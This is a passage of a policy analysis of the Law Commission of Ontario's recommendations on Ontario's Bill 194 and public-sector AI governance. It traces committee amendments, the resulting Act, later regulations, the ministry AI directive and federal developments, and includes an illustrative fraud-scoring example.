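The LCO did not recommend banning any of them. It was "not prepared to recommend definitive prohibitions" before a broad public consultation, and it noted that more than 20 American jurisdictions had restricted police use of facial recognition in different ways. It said that a list of prohibited uses would be better in the statute than in regulations, but it gave the committee no such list. Its draft left the criteria for prohibitions to regulations, the method it had criticised in both submissions.

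The government had reason to be cautious about much of the LCO's list, which was too rough to enact. The EU bans software that predicts crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, and software that infers emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The LCO named predictive policing and emotion recognition without such limits. A ban on systems that "include misleading information" could cover any chatbot that makes mistakes, including the province's own staff assistant. But the LCO had asked the government in 2021 to start identifying systems to prohibit, so the government could have drafted at least one narrow ban by late 2024.

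That same day, Thomas told the committee that the most common prohibition around the world was on real-time facial recognition surveillance, and gave the example of cameras monitoring people as they pass Queen's Park, the seat of the legislature. He considered exceptions for known fugitives, terrorism and kidnapping reasonable. He told the members, "what we recommend is that there, in fact, be prohibitions like that."

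The LCO consistently singled out real-time facial recognition, but it varied in how firmly it opposed it. The technology was a concern in 2021, came first on the LCO's list of candidates for prohibition in 2024, and was Thomas's example at the hearing. The 2024 submissions also corrected the confusion of 2021 by listing prohibited and high-risk uses separately and noting that the EU ban has exceptions. But a member who listened to Thomas would have concluded that the LCO wanted an immediate ban, which it was not ready to recommend in its submission.

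His exceptions also needed more work. To find one fugitive in a crowd, a camera has to scan every face in it. Without limits on time and place, or a requirement for a judge's approval, police could justify permanent surveillance because there is always somebody to look for. The LCO's criminal justice excerpt mentions judicial authorization among the rules adopted elsewhere, but neither its draft nor Thomas's testimony applied that requirement to these exceptions.

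Chris Glover, the opposition member, also asked about Clearview AI, a company whose software compares a suspect's photograph with images taken from the internet. Thomas said that some police services had used it and that the privacy commissioner had found such wide collection inappropriate. He supported "guardrails" on police use of facial recognition in investigations, a milder position than a ban. *Ontario Bill 194*, a brief from the Dais think tank (Tessono, Gibson and colleagues, 2024), used the same episode to show how weak internal controls can be. The federal privacy commissioner had found serious gaps in how the Royal Canadian Mounted Police tracked and assessed new ways of collecting personal information.

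The Clearview case also shows a gap in the LCO's list. Bill 194 would regulate public bodies, but Clearview is a private company that builds its own database. A rule against scraping faces would not stop a police service from buying access to faces a company had already scraped, so Ontario would also need to ban or restrict the use of such databases.

The government did not fill the gap the LCO left. The Auditor General of Ontario reported in May 2026 that the responsible ministry had not identified any prohibited uses, although the Act lets the province ban uses of AI by regulation.

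### An AI Commissioner

Bill 194 allowed regulations to require that "an individual" oversee an organization's use of AI, but that person could be an employee. The LCO also wanted oversight by someone outside the government, for reasons it took from the New Zealand Law Foundation. People affected by an algorithm usually lack the knowledge or money to challenge it. They also see only their own case, and discrimination is often visible only across thousands of cases.

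In June the LCO supported independent oversight but was "less certain" about where to put it, since the IPC and the OHRC already had related mandates. By November the LCO no longer expressed this doubt and had drafted a proposal for a new officer of the legislature, the AI Commissioner. The legislature would appoint the commissioner after a panel with one member from each recognized party unanimously chose a candidate. The Speaker would chair the panel but not vote. The legislature could bypass the panel only by unanimous consent.

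This procedure would stop a majority government from appointing an ally. The LCO had noted complaints that the commissioner in a proposed federal AI law would lack independence, so the precaution is understandable. The procedure would also give each party a veto, and the draft did not say who would do the job if the panel deadlocked.

The commissioner's powers were much vaguer. The draft gave the office whatever powers and duties "this or any other Act" prescribed, but the only job it assigned was the two-year review. It did not empower the commissioner to demand documents, investigate complaints or stop a harmful system. The LCO's explanation mentioned systemic oversight, policy guidance and "potentially" investigations, but the clause included none of these. The section on internal responsibility was also flawed because it named the "Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the program",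 a title taken from the federal Directive, and school boards and hospitals have no such position.

Tessono and colleagues suggested giving an existing body, such as the IPC, the resources and powers to oversee the Act. That would have been quicker, because the IPC already had staff, independence from ministers and experience with public-sector data. But its mandate is privacy and access to information, so it would have needed new expertise, or a formal role for the OHRC, to deal with discrimination. It was probably still the better choice for a bill that was days from its final amendments, because an established office with a few added powers could have done more than a new office with almost none.

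A later case supports independent oversight but does not settle who should provide it. Ontario bought an online identity service that uses facial recognition, and the Auditor General examined the vendor's tests. One test used 214 people, a sample the vendor itself reported was too small. Another covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either test, although its own directive required representative data. The Auditor General found the problem as an outsider with access to the documents, but her office already existed and she was not an AI specialist.

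### An invented example: scoring claimants for fraud

Suppose a provincial benefits office buys software that gives every claimant a fraud score. If the score is above a threshold, the office suspends payments until an investigator checks the file. The vendor tests the software on 10,000 old files, 2,000 of which belong to people with disabilities.

| | Claimants with disabilities | Other claimants |
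|---|---|---|
| Files | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 240 | 360 |
| Flagged, with fraud on record | 30 | 90 |
| Flagged, with no fraud on record | 210 | 270 |
| Share of all files flagged with no fraud on record | 10.5% | 3.4% |

The software wrongly flags people with disabilities about three times as often as other people. A claimant whose payments stop cannot see this from her own file.

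Suppose the bill is in force as introduced, and the government has made regulations that apply section 5 to this office and require a public notice about its AI. The office states on its website that it uses AI to protect the programme, and it writes a short accountability framework. No rule requires it to compare error rates for different groups, or to publish them if it does. The office writes to the claimant that her file is under review. The Human Rights Code still protects her, but she has no reason to suspect that software flagged her file.

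Under the LCO's draft, the office would have to register the system before using it and assess its effects on human rights. A competent assessment would reveal the gap in the table. It should also cover the reliability of the old files, since they record only the fraud that investigators found, and investigators may have looked harder at some groups. If the regulations classed the system as high-risk, the office would also have to get an independent audit of the data and publish the assessment. The claimant would learn that software was involved in suspending her payments, and she could use the published figures in a human rights complaint.

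It is less clear when the office would have to notify her, because the draft required notice "prior to deployment", before the software had affected anyone. The office might send every claimant a general letter months before it suspended her payments. It could also deploy the software despite the bad results. It would have to take steps to reduce the risk, perhaps by having an investigator check each file before payments stopped, but it would not need anyone's approval to launch, and the AI Commissioner could not block it.

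The office would probably object to publishing how the software works, because people who commit fraud could learn to avoid its triggers. The LCO's draft had no exemption for this. A regulation could have required the office to publish the types of data and the error rates but let it keep the threshold and the weight of each factor confidential.

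## What became of the commission's advice?

On 21 November 2024, six days after Thomas testified, the Standing Committee on Justice Policy went through Bill 194 clause by clause, with 32 numbered amendments before it. The government moved two, and both passed. The other 30 came from the New Democratic Party (NDP), the official opposition. The committee defeated 27 of them, Chris Glover withdrew one, and the chair, Lorne Coe, ruled two out of order. Most of the recorded votes were six to one, with Glover alone against the government members.

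There was little room to bargain over the bill because the Ontario Legislature had set a timetable that closed the list of amendments in advance. According to the legislature's transcript, when a government member objected that publishing cyber security directives might help attackers, Glover asked whether he could reword his amendment, and the clerk told him he could not.

### The amendments

Several NDP amendments overlapped with the LCO's recommendations, but the LCO may not have inspired them. Glover attributed most of his proposals to Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner. His colleague Kristyn Wong-Tam cited the LCO once, for the view that legislation should come with a human rights framework.

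The first amendment would have confirmed that the IPC's existing powers applied to public bodies under the new Act. Brian Riddell, who gave the government's reasons on most amendments, said that Schedule 1 of the bill already set out the IPC's oversight role and that further powers would reduce the government's flexibility. Schedule 1, which became EDSTA, gives the IPC no role. The commissioner's new powers were in Schedule 2, which amended the freedom-of-information statute. Will Bouma suggested that the commissioner resign, win a seat and become the minister, so that an elected person would provide the oversight. Wong-Tam replied that the reason for having a commissioner was her independence from the government. The committee defeated the amendment, and the vote was not recorded because Glover asked for a recorded vote too late.

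It was a much smaller step than the AI Commissioner the LCO wanted, because it would have kept the IPC within its existing mandate.

The committee's only substantive change to EDSTA narrowed its scope. The government removed the Legislative Assembly from the definition of a public sector entity by a vote of six to one. Brian Saunderson said this preserved the separation between the legislature and the executive. That is a reasonable ground, since cabinet would otherwise regulate the body that holds it to account. Applying a minister's framework to the courts raises a similar difficulty.

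Amendment 4 came closest to the LCO's overall plan. It would have required the minister to develop a governance framework for public-sector AI that was transparent, accountable and respectful of privacy and human rights. Public bodies would have had to assess a system's risks before developing or deploying it, and undergo independent compliance reviews. The amendment also addressed the LCO's complaint about regulations made out of public view by requiring the government to publish a draft, take comments and consult the IPC before making any regulation.

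Riddell said that the framework duplicated existing ones and would make it harder to adapt to new technology. The first objection was weak on AI, because the province's AI directive did not take effect until ten days later and covers only ministries and provincial agencies. The second was stronger, because the consultation rules had no exception for emergencies and the bill also dealt with cyber attacks. The amendment also included unrelated requirements, such as storing Ontario data in Ontario and supporting Ontario creators through procurement. The committee defeated it six to one.

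The NDP then tried to strengthen section 5, the main AI provision. Amendment 10 would have made public bodies publish the results of any compliance assessment, much as the LCO wanted them to publish audits. Riddell warned that hackers could exploit the details. Glover answered that he was asking only for people to know when they were dealing with AI. That misdescribed his amendment, because the bill already required the bodies it covered to inform the public about their use of AI, subject to regulations. The amendment added only the assessment results, and nobody discussed which results a public body could safely release.

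Amendment 11 would have required a process for complaints about AI systems. Riddell called it redundant because regulations could require the same thing.

Amendment 12 would have banned a list of uses, including social scoring, behavioural manipulation, scraping faces from the internet for facial recognition, and predictive policing based solely on profiling. This went further than the LCO, which wanted a public consultation before it recommended definite bans. Riddell called the list over-restrictive and said that ethical guidelines already covered many of the concerns. He had a point about one item, "automated decision making", which the amendment neither defined nor limited. Read literally, it would have stopped AI from approving even a routine, undisputed application. But he gave no example of a beneficial use the other bans would have prevented. The committee rejected amendments 10,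 11 and 12 six to one.

Even amendment 12 would not have banned anything by itself, because it applied only to a body "to which this section applies", and section 5 applied to no body until a regulation named it. No member moved the LCO's rewrite of section 5(1), which would have covered every public body at once, or its proposal to add police and courts to the definition.

The committee never voted on adding human rights wording to the preamble. Early in the session, when Glover and Wong-Tam raised human rights, Bouma and Saunderson said the subject belonged with the preamble, and Coe told members to wait. When Glover later moved a preamble recognizing the importance of "safeguarding privacy and human rights", Coe ruled it out of order. After second reading, a committee can make a substantive change to a preamble only if other amendments to the bill make the change necessary, and the committee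 had passed no such amendments. The same rule would have blocked the LCO's first recommendation, which was also to amend the preamble.

### The Act and the ten recommendations

The bill passed third reading and received royal assent on 25 November, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024). The table compares the LCO's November recommendations with the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024). "Partly adopted" means the Act has a weaker version of the safeguard. Each of these weaker versions was already in the bill when the government introduced it.

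| LCO recommendation | Result | What the law contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human rights and procedural fairness in the preamble | Not adopted | The original preamble, which mentions only privacy |
| 2. Coverage of all public bodies, including police and courts | Not adopted | AI duties only for bodies that regulations name |
| 3. AI registry and notice to people affected | Partly adopted | Public information as regulations require; no registry or right to personal notice |
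| 4. Provincial accountability framework with impact assessments | Partly adopted | Each body develops its own framework; no impact assessment |
| 5. Risk categories and risk management | Partly adopted | Risk management steps set by regulation; no categories |
| 6. AI Commissioner and a responsible official in each body | Partly adopted | Oversight by an individual, if regulations require it; no commissioner |
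| 7. Public review within two years | Not adopted | No review |
| 8. Consultation on prohibited and restricted uses | Not adopted | Power to prohibit uses by regulation; no duty to consult |
| 9. Pause on high-risk systems and no exemption for existing ones | Not adopted | No provision on either |
| 10. Priority for key regulations, with public participation | Not adopted | No deadlines and no duty to consult |

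The two-year review might have mattered most by now. The LCO's draft would have required the AI Commissioner to conduct a public review of the Act and its regulations by 25 November 2026.

Kosseim called the bill "arguably the most consequential" of the legislative session. According to *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (Singh, 2024), she believed Ontarians should be concerned about the bill's lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight. The committee had defeated amendments on these subjects less than two weeks earlier.

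### A law in force without AI rules

The AI provisions, sections 5 to 8, have been in force since 29 January 2025 under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). The legislature has not amended them, but section 5 still needs a regulation specifying which bodies it covers and in what circumstances.

The Government of Ontario has made two regulations under the Act, both on 12 March 2026 and in effect since 1 July. According to the government's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page, the first, *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), applies to hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. They must assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. The second, *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), requires school boards to give notice when they share a student's personal digital information with a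 third-party software application. That could include an AI tutoring program, but the duty applies whether or not the software uses AI.

Neither regulation applies the AI sections to anyone. The law firm Hicks Morley noted the omission in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). In August 2026 the Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* page still described rules for the broader public sector as "potential requirements", with no draft or date. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a September entry in its AI policy database, classifies the Act as binding but describes its benefits as expected "if regulations are approved".

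This timing weakens the government's main argument for using regulations. Todd McCarthy had said that statutes were too slow for AI. The legislature took just over six months to pass Bill 194. Cabinet then took almost 16 months to make its first regulations under the legislation, and by September 2026 it had made none on AI.

The Act also limits how much any future AI regulation could help someone harmed by a system. Under section 12, neither the Act nor its regulations create a private law duty of care, so a claimant could not use them to establish the duty needed to sue for negligence. Under section 13, a decision remains valid even if the public body broke the rules. Together, these sections leave the claimant with whatever remedies other laws provide.

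Section 14 states that if EDSTA or its regulations conflict with any other Act or regulation, the other one prevails. Saunderson told the committee that the section specifically required compliance with the Human Rights Code, but it does not mention the Code. The Code takes precedence under this general rule, as would an ordinary regulation on welfare or policing that conflicted with a future AI rule.

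### The directive for ministries

Ontario's working rules are in the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which cabinet's management board issued and can change without a vote in the legislature. The directive applies to ministries and provincial agencies. Before using AI in a policy, programme or service, a ministry must document the problem it wants to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It then identifies the risks, assigns a risk level, applies controls proportionate to it and monitors the results. Each year, it must report its uses of AI and their risks to the ministry responsible for the directive.

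The ministry must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system or when AI is involved in a decision directly affecting them, and it must offer a way to ask about it. Agencies have similar duties. The directive's principles also address matters that EDSTA omits, such as meaningful explanations and respect for the Charter and the Human Rights Code.

Ministries now follow a fair part of the LCO's advice, but under a directive, the legal form the LCO considered inadequate. The directive does not ban any use of AI, create independent oversight or require ministries to publish their risk assessments. Cabinet's management board can exempt a ministry in exceptional circumstances. Later guidance is to set out how the rules apply to systems already in use. An associate deputy minister must review the directive at least every two years, so the first review would be due about now, but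 it does not have to be public.

If the benefits office that scored claimants for fraud belonged to a ministry, the directive would require it to disclose that AI was involved in its decisions and to tell claimants where to ask about it. The office would not have to tell them the error rates, and the directive states that it creates no new way to challenge a decision. A municipal office using the same software would have no duties under the directive.

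Internal rules also depend on officials applying them. In 2026 the Auditor General found that a ministry had accepted weak tests of facial recognition software, so a mandatory directive had not ensured a proper check. A statute alone would not have fixed this, but the independent audits the LCO wanted for risky systems might have.

On its page *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, the Government of Ontario calls the province the first in Canada to establish guardrails for public-sector AI. Those guardrails do not cover hospitals, school boards, municipalities or local police.

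In January 2026, the IPC and the OHRC presented joint principles to try to fill part of this gap. Global News reported that the commissioners called the guidance "urgent and pressing" because the province's AI regulations were still unfinished. Kosseim said that the government had only "high-level principles", which applied directly to ministries. She was right about where the directive applies, but it also imposes specific duties. The law professor Teresa Scassa likewise attributed the gap to the province's delay.

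The Ontario Human Rights Commission describes the joint principles as a complement to the directive, with more emphasis on human rights and privacy. The two regulators have also published a comparison of the two documents to help public bodies use them together. The principles are not legally enforceable, but the regulators have said that they will "ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI, according to *AI Governance Reimagined*, a commentary by the law firm Lerners. A hospital that ignores the principles therefore takes some risk if either regulator receives a complaint about its software. The principles also use EDSTA's definition of AI, one of the few parts of the Act's AI provisions to have had any practical use.

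### What the LCO has said since

The LCO has since concentrated on criminal justice and the federal government. In May 2025 it was consulting on AI in policing and the courts. In Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI*, LCO counsel Ryan Fritsch described Canada as relatively cautious in adopting AI. The LCO published detailed papers from the project that year and expected to release its final report in spring 2026.

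Thomas was the contact for the Law Commission of Ontario's *National Sprint on Canada's AI Strategy* (2025), submitted that October to a 30-day federal consultation. It asked Ottawa for four things:

- legislation on the federal government's own use of AI;
- action on AI in criminal justice;
- strategies for building human rights and procedural fairness into AI systems;
- a public consultation on prohibited and high-risk uses.

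The submission repeats much of the advice Ontario had declined, but it also addresses some gaps in the LCO's draft amendments to Bill 194. It calls for a duty to measure, correct and audit bias, and for dedicated remedies so that people can challenge both an AI system and an individual decision. Its proposed oversight would cover specific systems as well as AI in general. More than four years after first asking Ontario to identify AI uses to ban, the LCO was still asking for a consultation on prohibitions.

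On criminal justice, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) found that most Canadian police services could adopt predictive policing or facial recognition without telling the public. No federal or provincial rule required them to assess the effect on rights first, or to get a warrant before using a high-risk system. The LCO credited the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Toronto Police Service with developing their own policies, but worried that standards would differ between forces. The risk of inconsistency is a better argument for provincial or federal rules than the LCO's mistaken claim that Bill 194 could not cover the police. The LCO held back its own proposals for legislation until the final report.

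The submission also argued that public trust had to come before wider use of AI. It cited a KPMG study in which only 34 per cent of Canadians trusted AI systems, one of the lowest levels among the countries surveyed. The figure is evidence that trust is low, but not that legislation on government AI would raise it.

The LCO twice credited EDSTA with provisions the Act does not contain. It listed the Act among frameworks that contain "red lines" or identify high-risk uses in advance, and among those with oversight requirements like the AI and Data Commissioner in a proposed federal law. EDSTA itself prohibits no use of AI, identifies none as high-risk and requires no independent oversight. Elsewhere in the same submission, the LCO criticised the Act for having no risk categories.

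Ottawa has since acted on AI, though not clearly on the LCO's main request. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported a new federal AI strategy and a privacy bill in June 2026. A consultation on AI transparency followed in July (*Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*, Canadian HR Reporter, 2026). It covered how to regulate deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, which is a different subject from the software officials use to decide benefits or bail.

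### Whether there was a growing consensus

In its November 2024 *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations*, the Law Commission of Ontario said that its amendments would align the province with "a growing national and international consensus on appropriate AI legislation". Its leading examples were the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

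The EU's Act was the only legislation already in force. AIDA was a bill, and the LCO later acknowledged that it would have applied to public-sector AI only indirectly. The US order and the Canadian directive were executive instruments, the kind of rule the LCO considered insufficient for Ontario.

AIDA died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. President Trump revoked the executive order the same month. In July 2026 the EU amended its Act to delay the duties for high-risk systems, although it also added prohibitions. The LCO had named the EU Act and the US order in 2024 as the most comprehensive and significant frameworks abroad, but in October 2025 it named only the EU Act and wrote of "emerging international standards".

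The claim is better supported for the content of the rules than for their legal form. The federal directive survived, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems but didn't abandon them, and Ontario's directive requires risk assessment and disclosure. Governments that accept these practices still disagree about whether to put them in a statute.

The revocation of the US order also supports the LCO's case for legislation, though it weakens the claim of consensus. A new president could revoke the order alone, whereas the EU had to pass amendments to delay its Act. McCarthy could reply that the delay shows the danger of fixing detailed duties and dates in a statute. But the EU changed its law within two years of its entry into force, and by then Ontario's method, which was meant to be faster, had produced no AI regulation.
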